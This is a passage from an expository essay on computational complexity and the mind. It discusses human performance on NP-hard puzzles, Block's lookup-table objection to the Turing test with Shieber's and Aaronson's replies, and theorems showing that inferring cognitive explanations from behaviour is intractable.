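In a 2015 dissertation, Sarah Carruthers doubted that people in these experiments are working on the problem they have been given. Except on the smallest maps, they cannot tell whether a tour is the shortest, so they cannot know when they have finished. In *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, MacGregor (2017) tested how people judge length by showing twenty people pairs of tours through the same points, almost equal in length. When one tour crossed itself, they judged it to be longer in 66%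 of pairs, although it was nearly always slightly shorter. When neither tour crossed itself, they tended to judge the one that enclosed less area to be shorter.

These cues are sensible, because removing a crossing always shortens a tour. But someone who relies on them may be trying to draw a neat, compact loop rather than minimise length. Even when the experimenter states the problem, researchers need further evidence that people are solving it.

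### Aaronson's answer

Aaronson sees no reason to believe that humans can solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and excellent reasons to believe that they can't. If they could solve arbitrary instances in polynomial time, he says, that would be excellent evidence that no ordinary computer can simulate a person efficiently.

Aaronson's main example is factoring. Finding the prime factors of a large number is in NP, so anyone who could solve NP-complete problems quickly could also factor enormous numbers quickly. People are very bad at this, and computers are better. He doubts that people can even solve every problem in P efficiently. For example, deciding whether a number is prime takes polynomial time only with a sophisticated method, which a person would have to work through laboriously with pencil and paper.

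He allows that people might be faster than computers on some special cases. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. If a programmer writes this problem as a long logical formula, many standard programs for solving such formulas will try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Complexity theorists have proved that whole classes of algorithms have this weakness. But a program that can count can solve the problem immediately, so the example shows a limit of those algorithms and not of computers in general.

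In the early 2010s, Aaronson judged that people were, for the time being, vastly better than computers at noticing global patterns in puzzles. He suggested that they might also be better at searches with more meaningful structure, such as designing faster algorithms. That advantage has since become hard to defend, at least for designing algorithms, because an AI model originated the faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths published in October 2026. His main point did not depend on people having this advantage. He argued that anyone who thinks people have a special gift for patterns must say what the patterns are and why no polynomial-time program could ever detect them.

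### Instances of very different difficulty

In the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, each item has a value and a weight, and the goal is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight instances on a computer, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. Each instance had 10 or 12 items, according to *Not so smart?*, a later study of "smart" drugs that used the same eight instances.

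Participants found the best packing in 37.4% of attempts. They tried 14 sets of items on average, while an instance had about 1,400 ways to fill the knapsack. Trying sets at random would have succeeded about 10% of the time, so they were searching systematically. On average, their packings were worth 97.4% as much as the best one, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random.

The choice of score affects how skilled people appear. Packing 97% of the possible value almost every time looks like near mastery of an NP-hard problem, while finding the best packing about a third of the time does not. The two scores also moved in opposite directions, with the submitted packings closest in value to the best one on the instances where the fewest people found it.

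Success rates ranged from 2.7% of attempts on the hardest instance to 74.4% on the easiest. NP-hardness can't explain this difference, because all eight are instances of the same NP-hard problem. Murawski and Bossaerts looked for the explanation in how far a simple "greedy" method falls short on each instance. This method packs items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and skips any that no longer fit.

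For example, suppose the weight limit is 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 12, while B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 9. The greedy method takes A first because it offers the most value for its weight. Nothing else then fits, so the total value is 12, while B and C together would be worth 18. A method that tries each item as the first choice and fills the rest greedily finds this better packing when it starts with B. The number of items a solver must choose this way before the greedy method reaches the best packing is called Sahni-k, and here it is 1. A higher Sahni-k means there are more combinations to try.

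People succeeded less often when Sahni-k was higher and when there were more items. In the first few steps, they tended to choose the items with the most value for their weight, as the greedy method does. The drug study found the same relationship with Sahni-k, but it used the same eight instances, so it can't show that the measure would work on others.

### The worst case and the typical case

A problem counts as NP-hard because of its worst instances, which may be rare. Acuña and Parada (2010) suggest in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* that this largely explains the apparent paradox of people doing well on such problems. In their view, most instances are not really hard, and people, like good computer heuristics, exploit their structure.

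One experiment tested whether people search selectively. Twenty-eight people worked on 28 travelling salesman maps and drew 6,441 tours in total. They were told the length of each tour they drew and could try again as often as they liked. When they revised a tour, they were more likely to keep a link that belonged to the shortest tour than one that did not, although nobody had told them which links those were. This ability faded over repeated attempts, as if they were running out of ideas. The experiment is good evidence that people search selectively, but it does not show how rare hard instances are.

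Computer scientists study typical difficulty by generating random instances and measuring how long algorithms take on average. For many NP-complete problems, the hard instances are concentrated in a narrow band. In 3-SAT, this band is a range of values for the number of clauses per variable. When there are few clauses per variable, most formulas have many solutions, and a search soon finds one. When there are many, most formulas have no solution, and contradictions tend to appear early in the search. In between, an algorithm may have to explore many promising assignments before it finds a solution or rules one out. For very large formulas, the change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable.

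In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested whether people, like algorithms, have the most trouble near the point where random instances change from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable. They turned 3-SAT into a game in which each clause is a light bulb with three switches, and the player must decide whether some setting of the switches lights every bulb. Twenty-four people each received 64 instances with five variables and had up to 110 seconds for each. With so few variables, the change came at 4.8 clauses per variable instead of the 4.267 found in large instances.

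Five variables have 2^5 = 32 possible settings. Each random clause rules out one-eighth of them, so a formula with m clauses has 32 × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This calculation shows how quickly the solutions disappear:

| Clauses per variable | Clauses | Average number of solutions | Solvable instances | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.4 | Nearly all | Higher |
| 4.8 | 24 | 1.3 | About half | Lower |
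| 7 | 35 | 0.3 | Few | Higher |

People gave the right answer in 87% of trials overall, but the odds of a right answer were about five times as high outside the band as inside it. Accuracy did not clearly differ between formulas with few clauses and those with many. In the study's travelling salesman task, 23 people each decided whether any tour of 20 cities was shorter than a given limit, and the odds of a right answer were about eight times as high outside the band. The study also included data from an earlier experiment with six-item knapsacks, where the odds were nearly four times as high outside the band.

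The time people spent followed the band less closely. In the light-bulb game, they spent about 39 seconds less on formulas with few clauses than on those in the band, but about 8 seconds more on formulas with many clauses, probably because 35 clauses take longer to read than 24. In the travelling salesman task, people spent about 8 seconds less on generous limits than on those in the band, but their times on impossible limits and on those in the band did not clearly differ.

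Franco and colleagues generated these puzzles randomly, drawing the parts of each from uniform distributions. They leave open whether the band would predict difficulty for everyday problems. When someone plans errands around a town, for example, the shops are not randomly scattered.

### Measuring a single instance

The position of the band predicts average difficulty, but two instances with the same number of clauses can differ greatly in difficulty. Franco and colleagues therefore also measured what they call instance complexity, which is the distance between the target and the best achievable result, scaled to the size of the puzzle. Instances are harder when this distance is small. Suppose the items in a knapsack puzzle are worth 100 in total and the best packing is worth 62. If the question is whether any packing reaches 60, the distance is 2/100 = 0.02, and a solver has to come very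 close to the best packing to answer yes. If the target is 40, the distance is 0.22, and many packings reach it.

This measure accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesman instances and 47% for knapsacks, but only 17% for 3-SAT. It is weaker on 3-SAT partly because the puzzle asks whether every clause can be satisfied, which is also the best possible result, so every solvable formula has a distance of zero. The measure therefore can't distinguish easy solvable formulas from hard ones. Fewer solutions can indicate a harder formula, since in all three puzzles people were more accurate on solvable instances that had more solutions.

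Calculating either measure requires first solving the instance or a harder version of it, so neither can be used to predict how difficult an unsolved puzzle will be. This is not a serious problem for research, since computers can easily solve puzzles small enough for people.

The measures also give some evidence of how people think. On instances where the right answer was no, people searched longer when the limit was only just out of reach. Someone who tried possibilities at random and gave up after a while would search for about as long on all such instances. Franco and colleagues conclude that participants were ruling out whole groups of possibilities without trying each one. In the light-bulb game, for instance, a player might notice a few bulbs that can never all be lit together.

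Brain activity is also related to hardness, according to Franco's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Computational complexity of decisions*, which includes a brain-scanning study of the knapsack task.

### Methods that suit people

The measures in these studies don't capture how a person approaches a puzzle, and Pantsar argues that this matters. He calls a method "humanly optimal" if it works best for people with a particular training and set of tools, even if a computer could use a faster one. For example, a student proving that a continuous curve running from below zero to above zero must cross zero will usually draw the curve first. The drawing helps the student find the proof, though it is not part of the formal proof and would be extra work for a computer. The best method for people can also vary between cultures, for example between those that teach arithmetic with an abacus and those that use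 written sums.

Some of the extra work is involuntary. People take longer to say that 71 is larger than 65 than to say that 79 is larger than 65, although the first digit is enough to decide in both cases. The usual explanation is that people automatically treat numerals as quantities, and close quantities are harder to tell apart. Practice does not remove the effect. The best algorithm takes the same number of steps for both pairs, so counting its steps alone would predict no difference.

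The knapsack results fit Pantsar's distinction. Dynamic programming, a well-known exact method, builds a table of the best packings for smaller knapsacks. Murawski and Bossaerts expected people not to use it, because it needs far more working memory than people have. Sahni-k, which is based on a method closer to what people do, predicted success, but a measure of instance size based on dynamic programming did not. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only eight instances.

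Instance complexity leaves about a quarter of the variation in accuracy unexplained for tours, about half for knapsacks and most of it for 3-SAT. Some of the remainder must be chance, since only about two dozen people attempted each tour or formula. Some may come from the way people see and handle the puzzle, as the experiment with coloured cities suggests. Franco and colleagues conjecture that a clearer display would raise accuracy overall without changing which instances are harder. To test this, an experimenter would have to present the same instances in several forms.

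## The lookup table that could pass for a person

A puzzle score shows how often people find the right answer, but little about how they find it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its answers. He imagined a machine that could reply as sensibly as a person in any conversation of up to an hour, yet had no intelligence.

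Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This view grew out of the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

To build Block's machine, programmers go through every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's sentences make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's answer, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. In a smaller version, the programmers choose a single reply to each thing the judge might type, perhaps the reply that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.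 The stored conversations then form a tree that branches only where the judge types.

Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. Block compared the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that the copyist can play chess.

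### The size of the table

A 1,000-character conversation written with 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks) is one of 30^1000 possible strings, or about 10^1477. The observable universe contains fewer than 10^82 atoms, so a table with one entry per atom could not cover every string of even 56 characters, about ten words.

Most of those strings are gibberish, and the table does not need a branch for every reply the machine could give, but it would still be too large without them. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies roughly 2^1000 plausible texts of 1,000 characters. Block assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences.

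| What the table has to cover | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|
| Every string of 1,000 characters over 30 symbols | 10^1477 |
| The judge's half of those strings | 10^739 |
| Every plausible English text of 1,000 characters | 10^301 |
| The judge's half of those texts | 10^150 |
| Block's conversations of 100 sentences | 10^1500 |

A more realistic test needs a far larger table. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) let the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, using mostly the 10,000 most common words. He counted about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn, so a 50-turn interview needs more than 10^17,000 entries.

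### What a finite table shows about computability

Aaronson uses the table against people who argue that no computer could ever pass for a person, such as Roger Penrose, who relied on Gödel's theorem. In practice, people decide that someone is conscious after a short exchange, and Aaronson generously allows 10^20 bits for it. Under any such limit, there are finitely many possible conversations, and a finite table can list what a given person would say next in each. So some program gives exactly that person's replies. Computability theory is only about whether a program exists, so it can't show that no computer could pass for a person.

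Penrose replied that a computer might also give the right output by chance, which has nothing to do with understanding. Aaronson answers that Penrose has then given up looking for a task that people can do and computers can't, and is relying instead on what happens inside the machine.

Complexity theory distinguishes the table from a person by how each grows. Each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 30, while a brain stays the same size however long the conversation lasts. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could have claimed instead that any program able to pass the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the test. If so, no computer that fits in the observable universe could simulate a brain. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this claim and little hope of a proof, since nobody has yet proved even that P ≠ NP.

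A table filled at random almost certainly has no short program equivalent to it, because there are only about 2^(10^15) programs of at most 10^15 bits, but 2^(10^150) ways to fill a table of 10^150 entries with yes or no. A person's replies are a special case, because a brain of limited size produces them. Anyone who thinks that only an enormous table could reproduce them has to explain how the brain produces them without one, and why no computer could do the same.

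Language models make the claim harder to defend. A model of a trillion 16-bit numbers takes up 1.6 × 10^13 bits. By Shannon's estimate, a table with one entry for each of those bits would cover plausible English texts of only about 44 characters, yet such models hold fluent conversations thousands of characters long. People disagree about whether they pass a strict Turing test, but their fluency can't come from a table of all possible conversations.

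### How long a table could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the size of the table to defend the Turing test. One can answer Block by requiring an intelligent machine to reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block objected that this requirement is about the inside of the machine, so anyone who adds it has conceded his point. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argued that a conversation can still reveal whether a machine meets this requirement.

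The first step is to infer a general ability from a sample, much as the share of randomly thrown darts that hit red indicates how much of a board is red. Suppose a judge holds k randomly chosen conversations with the machine, and it replies sensibly in at least 75% of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of scoring that well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof, in which the questioner ends up convinced with a small, calculable chance of error. A pure table that passed would therefore almost certainly have to store replies for at least half of all possible conversations.

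The second step uses physics to limit how much the machine can store. Shieber assumed one bit in every cube with sides of 10^−35 metres, the smallest scale at which he thought storage possible, and calculated that the accessible universe could hold at most 10^184 bits. He rounded this up to 10^200. A table of that size could cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the universe held 10^1200 bits, the limit would be only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes.

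Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit further. Nothing travels faster than light, so storage is useless if its contents can't reach the judge before the test ends. The longest test a table could pass is therefore about 27 seconds, or 18 under a stricter physical limit based on the storage's surface area. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

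Shieber's calculation is weakest in assuming that the judge picks conversations at random. A much smaller table of replies to common questions might fool an unimaginative judge. Shieber notes that real judges can do better than chance by basing new questions on earlier replies, but this helps only if they probe the machine. His calculation also applies only to pure memorisation, not to a machine that combines a table with other methods.

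### What physical impossibility answers

Block anticipated the objection about size and replied that his machine only had to be logically possible. Shieber agrees that if intelligence is defined as the capacity to reply sensibly, a single conceivable exception refutes the definition, even one that the laws of nature rule out.

Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, which would let the tapes fit inside a human head. Shieber answers that, however finely matter divides, physics limits how much information a region can hold according to its surface area. This answer refutes the speculation but not Block's logical point.

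However, the test doesn't have to be a definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott discusses, argue that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well on the test thinks. Physical impossibility is a good answer to Block if the claim is limited in this way, because no machine in our universe that passes a searching test of several minutes can be a pure lookup table.

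McDermott disputes Block's other premise, that the table has no intelligence. If scientists wrote a program that models a human mind, standard methods for speeding up programs could in principle turn it into a table by working out every reply in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too. A defender of Block could object that the thinking took place when the table was made and that looking up the results is not thinking, but this objection assumes what Block set out to prove, that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies.

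### Whether a compact program understands

Multiplication shows why compactness might matter. A table of products for every pair of ten-digit numbers has about 8 × 10^19 entries, while long multiplication needs a short list of rules and about 100 single-digit products. A short program that always gets the right answer must rely on how multiplication works.

Some critics made a similar point against the philosopher John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols could produce good conversation without understanding Chinese. They replied that his example makes people picture something like a giant lookup table, while a program small enough to exist would need to represent concepts, learn and reason, and so would be much more like a mind. Aaronson is reluctant to endorse this reply, but he finds it extremely interesting because it would make the difference between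 polynomial and exponential growth part of what separates a mind from an imitation.

One difficulty is that compactness comes in degrees. If the judge gives a name and later asks for it, a pure table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program that stores the name can use one branch for all of them. Block thought that enough tricks of this sort might shrink the machine to a possible size without making it any smarter. McDermott replies that no known collection of tricks shrinks the table much, and that finding better ones would amount to serious AI research. Neither says how many tricks a program needs before it understands something.

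Block also described machines other than lookup tables that he considered arguably unintelligent. One predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so the resources it needs don't have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. He gave similar examples that simulate a person's neurons or psychology, though he later told Shieber that he had gone too far in what he wrote about such simulations. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have proved that every compact program able to pass the test is intelligent.

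### Growth rates and finite minds

Critics of the Tractable Cognition thesis objected that growth rates concern unlimited inputs, while human inputs are bounded. The lookup table takes this objection to its extreme. For inputs up to any fixed length, a program can find the right answer in a tree of stored answers by following one branch per character. Every problem with a limit on input length is therefore formally in P, including the travelling salesman problem for up to 1,000 cities. The tree would be impossibly large, but P is defined by the number of steps a program takes, with no limit on the program's size.

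Aaronson answers that it may make no sense to extend the Turing test to conversations of any length, because human conversational capacity is finite. To the extent that it does make sense, he asks whether the computation required grows polynomially or exponentially with the conversation's length. This makes the question precise, but it does not explain why the growth rate should matter for a creature that never receives very long inputs.

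Block saw a dilemma. If intelligence requires avoiding exponential growth altogether, people may not count as intelligent, since their mental processes may only postpone it long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine may count as intelligent too. Shieber's calculation weakens the second half of the dilemma, because a pure table can't postpone exponential growth for even half a minute.

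It also suggests that one way to apply growth rates to finite minds is to calculate the time or memory needed for inputs of the sizes people deal with. A table over 30 symbols needs about 24 million entries for 5 characters, 6 × 10^14 for 10 and 3 × 10^29 for 20, so it becomes impossible to build before it can cover a typical first sentence. Aaronson's example of a procedure that takes 1.00000001^n steps is also exponential, but its running time barely changes as the input grows from one character to 1,000. P ≠ NP does not provide such figures, because the instances on which a fast method fails may all be too large for a person to encounter.

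Another way is to treat human behaviour as the limited use of a mechanism that could go further. Someone who knows long multiplication can multiply longer numbers if given more paper, unlike someone who has only memorised a table of products. Noam Chomsky similarly says that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, setting aside boredom, limited memory and death. A growth rate then describes how the resources the mechanism needs would increase if those limits were relaxed.

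Block accepts that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this sense and that his machine does not. But he points out that describing this capacity requires a theory of the mind that separates the mechanisms for language from memory and motivation. Bounded behaviour alone can't show which mechanism is at work. Block suggests that if people could remember only 200 years of conversation, a machine whose stored conversations looped back to the start after 1,000 years might keep up with them indefinitely. Applying a growth rate to a mind therefore requires either figures for inputs of realistic size or independent evidence about the mechanism.

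### Prediction without explanation

A psychologist with a complete table for one person could predict everything that person would say in a short conversation and still not know why. van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, make this point with the tides. People could predict tides long before they could explain them by the Moon's gravity, and they still use tide tables, which are large lookup tables that give the tide for each date and time. The theory of gravity also implies that the Moon's pull on the tides would be about an eighth as strong if the Moon were twice as far away, a case for which a tide table has no entry.

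Making the table smaller would not turn it into an explanation. A short formula fitted to past water levels could replace a tide table without referring to the Moon. Similarly, a compact program could match a person's replies by steps unlike the person's own. It would simulate what the person says but be wrong as an algorithmic-level theory of how they think.

The table's size therefore rules out only one way of imitating a person. A smaller program might still do it, and scientists might still find the right explanation. Showing that either is infeasible would require a theorem about how much computation it takes to find the program or the explanation.

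## Proofs that inferring cognitive processes from behaviour is intractable

In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) proved eight theorems about how much computation it takes to find an explanation of behaviour. They start by observing that cognitive science is itself a cognitive activity, so if limited time and memory restrict what jurors can work out about a crime, the same is true of psychologists studying jurors.

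Psychologists usually blame slow progress on uncertainty. Measurements contain errors, future behaviour may differ from past behaviour, and several theories may fit the same data. Rich and colleagues imagine a scientist, Dr Conjectura, who has none of these problems, and ask how hard it would still be to find an explanation.

### The task of explaining perfect data

Dr Conjectura studies a system M and has a data set D. Each entry is a pair (s, b), which correctly records that M showed behaviour b in situation s. The situation might be a menu or a visual puzzle, and the behaviour might be a choice, a movement or a reaction time.

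A functional explanation, which corresponds to Marr's computational level, is a function F that gives the set of behaviours M may show in each situation. Dr Conjectura considers only a certain class of functions, which reflects what is already known or assumed about M, and describes them in some language, perhaps a mixture of English, mathematics and diagrams. Since an explanation has to fit into an article or a book, its description may have at most K symbols. The task is then:

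- Given: a data set D, produced by an unknown function of the assumed class, and a limit K, which is a whole number or infinity.
- Find: a description, at most K symbols long, of a function in the class that is consistent with D. If there is no such description, answer "none".

A function F is consistent with D if, for every pair (s, b) in D, F permits behaviour b in s.

At the algorithmic level, Dr Conjectura has to describe an algorithm that computes a consistent function. The language is like a programming language that contains only steps M could plausibly carry out. "The diner picks any dish worth at least 7" is enough for a functional explanation, but an algorithmic explanation must also specify how the diner finds such a dish. Solving one task does not necessarily solve the other, because many algorithms compute the same function, and a short program may compute a function that has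 no short description in the language of functions.

### The eight theorems

Rich and colleagues prove the same four results at each level:

| Limit on length | Result | Functions | Algorithms | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The task is uncomputable | Theorem 1 | Theorem 5 | Some languages |
| K symbols | The task is computable | Theorem 2 | Theorem 6 | All languages |
| K symbols | The task is intractable | Theorem 3 | Theorem 7 | Some tractable languages |
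| K symbols | Checking a proposed explanation is tractable | Theorem 4 | Theorem 8 | All tractable languages |

A tractable language describes only functions or algorithms that run in polynomial time. The negative results therefore hold even if M itself performs only easy computations.

If the length of a description is limited, the task is computable because Dr Conjectura can try every description. But there may be a great many to try. With 30 symbols, there are about 10^1477 possible texts of 1,000 characters, the same number that made the lookup table impossible.

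Without a limit, the search may never end. Suppose the situations are computer programs, and each theory in the language has the form "M answers 'stops' if the program stops within t steps, and 'runs on' otherwise", with t written as a row of t strokes. Each theory is easy to check. If M has answered "stops" for a program, some theory fits if and only if that program eventually stops. Otherwise, the right answer is "none". A method that always gave the right answer would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

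If a fitting explanation exists, Dr Conjectura will eventually find it by trying descriptions in order of length. The uncomputability results arise only because Dr Conjectura must also answer "none" when no explanation fits, and for a language like this one, no algorithm can always tell when to give up the search.

Theorems 3 and 4 together describe the gap between finding explanations and checking them, which is the kind of gap P versus NP is about. If P equalled NP, a fast way of checking explanations would guarantee a fast way of finding them, so Theorems 3 and 7 depend on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

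### Why a short explanation can be hard to find

Rich and colleagues give their proofs in a supplement, but Theorem 3 can be proved with a single hard language, and that language can be simple. Suppose Dr Conjectura wants to explain which meals a toddler refuses. Each theory is a list of disliked ingredients. Under each theory, the toddler refuses any meal containing at least one ingredient on the list and eats everything else.

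Say the toddler has refused three meals: peas, carrots and rice; carrots and fish; and fish and peas. No single ingredient is in all three, but the list "carrots, fish" explains every refusal. With 200 ingredients and a limit of ten per list, there are about 2 × 10^16 lists of ten, though checking each one takes a single pass through the meals.

The committee problem from the work on the adaptive toolbox, in which every guest outside a committee of ten must know at least one member, can be translated into the problem of explaining the toddler's refusals. Each guest stands for an ingredient, and there is one meal per guest, made from that guest's ingredient and the ingredients of everyone the guest knows. If the toddler refuses all the meals, a list of ten ingredients explains the refusals exactly when the ten matching guests form a suitable committee. A fast method for explaining the refusals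 would therefore also solve the committee problem fast, and the committee problem is NP-hard.

The task is hard only because the list has to be short. If the list could be any length, Dr Conjectura could include every ingredient the toddler has never eaten and check that each refused meal contains at least one of them. If a refused meal contains none of them, no other list would work either.

K also has to be able to grow. If journals never changed their page limit, the number of possible descriptions would be fixed, and extra data would only make each one take longer to check. Exhaustive search would then formally take polynomial time. By the standard van Rooij proposed in her dissertation, the task is fixed-parameter tractable for K, provided the alphabet and the language are fixed and the language is tractable. Exhaustive search is still impractical for explanations of 1,000 characters,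 but a computer could test all of the about 700 million explanations of six characters.

### Partial fits and simple systems

Rich and colleagues answer several objections in an imaginary dialogue. Dr Conjectura first objects that real data are noisy and incomplete. Rich and colleagues reply that more uncertainty can only make finding an explanation harder. This is reasonable if the aim is to find the true explanation, but it does not always hold for the task they define. A theory consistent with all the data stays consistent when observations go missing, and if only one observation remains, almost any theory will fit it.

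Dr Conjectura then suggests that an explanation need not fit all the data. Rich and colleagues answer that the task remains intractable even if the explanation has to fit only half of the data. In the toddler example, we can add one refusal of an empty plate for each refused meal. No list of ingredients can explain these added refusals, so a list that fits half of the enlarged data set must fit all the original meals. Finding such a list is therefore as hard as before.

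This result also depends on the language. If there are only two possible behaviours and the language includes both "always refuses" and "always eats", one of those two theories must fit at least half of the observations. That theory would count as a solution to the task as defined, even though nobody would accept it as an explanation.

In a third result, Rich and colleagues report that the task stays intractable even if M has few internal states and follows simple rules throughout. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. In a related theorem from 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that it is NP-hard to find a machine of this kind that has at most a given number of states and fits a given record of inputs and outputs.

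Gold's scientist has to work with whatever record is available. In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that the task becomes tractable if the learner can choose which inputs to test and receives a counterexample whenever a proposed machine is wrong. Psychologists can choose their experiments, but they cannot count on receiving a counterexample whenever their model is wrong. Their situation lies between Gold's and Angluin's, and the 2021 theorems do not cover it because they assume a fixed data set.

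### Whether scientists use the hard languages

The linking premise is that cognitive scientists face the task described in the theorems and state their theories in a language for which that task is hard. A language can easily fail to meet this condition. If it can express the theory that M may do anything at any time, the search ends immediately, because that theory is consistent with every data set.

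Rich and colleagues' illustration has this weakness. They describe a theory on which each person gives every option a value and picks any option whose value reaches some minimum. Dr Conjectura has to find values and a minimum that fit the choices in the data. But if every option has the same value, above the minimum, the theory permits every possible choice and fits any data. They say that their results hold under other definitions of "consistent", so a stricter definition could exclude theories that permit every choice. The toddler's lists also exclude them, because each list predicts exactly one response to each meal. Hard languages therefore do exist, but anyone who applies the theorems to a particular kind of theory has to show that its language is hard.

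Dr Conjectura raises a version of this point in the dialogue, saying that the search is already limited to one type of cognitive architecture. Rich and colleagues answer that their definitions allow for such limits and that the space of explanations is still astronomically large for any architecture with non-trivial computing power. But as with toolboxes, a large space doesn't by itself make a search hard. Rich and colleagues also argue that their results must apply to human cognition, since it is probably more complex than a system with few states.

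That inference is not valid in general, because a theory can be easier to find in a richer language. Suppose a commuter sometimes cycles to work. In one kind of theory, the commuter cycles whenever all the conditions in at least one of three sets hold, for example "dry and light", "late and no buses", or "warm and sunny". Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant proved in the 1980s that finding a theory of this form that fits the data is NP-hard.

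Another kind of theory is made of rules with up to three alternatives, such as "it is dry, or the commuter is late, or it is warm". The commuter cycles only when every rule holds. Taking one condition from each set in every possible way turns the theory above into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such rules. Any other theory of the first form converts in the same way, so rules can express at least as much. Yet theories made of rules are easy to search. With 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are about 10,700 possible rules. Dr Conjectura starts with all of them and crosses out each rule that failed on a day when the commuter cycled. If the remaining rules exclude every day on which the commuter did not cycle, they form a consistent theory. Otherwise, no theory of this form fits.

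The resulting theory may contain thousands of rules when three short sets of conditions would have been enough. A strict limit on length could make the task hard again. Whether the task is hard may therefore depend on how short an explanation must be for scientists to accept it, which the definitions don't specify.

### The same difficulty in other sciences

The definitions do not require M to be a mind, so the situations could be dates and the behaviours a planet's positions. Computer scientists and physicists have proved similar results about inference in other fields.

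*Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard* (Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf, 2010) studies how physicists work out the equation that governs a changing system. It assumes an experimenter has a perfect snapshot, which records how every possible starting state has changed after a given time. Even deciding whether any equation of the standard form could have produced that snapshot is NP-hard, for both classical and quantum systems, and more snapshots don't help.

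The difficulty is like reading a clock that has only one hand. If the hand points to 3 and later to 6, it may have made a quarter turn plus any number of full turns. A snapshot likewise doesn't reveal the number of full turns for each of several rotations in the system's mathematical description, so each candidate equation corresponds to a list of whole numbers, one for each rotation. Most candidates are physically impossible because they would produce negative probabilities. Ruling these out puts limits on the whole numbers and on their sums.

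Cubitt and colleagues designed snapshots in which these limits encode a logic puzzle. Each clause of the puzzle has three letters, exactly one of which must be true. A whole number represents each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The snapshot restricts each number to between −1/2 and 7/6, so it must be 0 or 1. It also restricts the sum of the three numbers in each clause to between 1/2 and 3/2, so the sum must be 1. A possible equation therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and the puzzle is NP-complete. The encoding survives small measurement errors because they shift the limits too little to allow another whole number.

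Physicists have nevertheless found many equations. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that the systems scientists encounter are typically much easier to analyse, but leave open why. They also give an exact method that takes exponential time but was practical for every quantum experiment of this kind done by 2010, because the systems were small.

Other forms of inference are also NP-hard. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022), Virgolin and Pissis proved this for finding a mathematical expression that models a set of data, which researchers had long done with heuristics. Tom Bylander and colleagues had proved in 1991 that finding a best explanation is NP-hard, where the best explanation is plausible, contains nothing superfluous and accounts for all the data. According to *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (2020), Bylander and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to a few features,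 such as hypotheses that exclude one another or cancel one another's effects. Finding a best explanation may be much easier in fields where hypotheses rarely interact in these ways.

The same kind of theorem applies to physics, so it can't explain why psychology has progressed more slowly. *Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?*, a post based on a paper by Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian, offers reasons that do distinguish the two. One is that evolution has already made people good at predicting one another, so a science of behaviour has to improve on a high starting point. The post also describes how sciences often progress by replacing a question with a more tractable one. Galileo, for example, timed balls rolling down smooth ramps instead of studying falling leaves, whose motion is much more complicated. Dr Conjectura can't do this, because the task fixes the data, the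 language and the length of the answer.

Rich and colleagues don't think cognitive science is hopeless. They compare their results with the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, which is roughly that no algorithm is best for every learning problem. They think that theorem is useful because it stops people looking for such an algorithm. The comparison also suggests that their results may have limited practical effect. Machine learning has advanced greatly since David Wolpert published a version of the theorem in 1996, because engineers only need methods that work on the data they have.

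### Whether cognitive science can be automated

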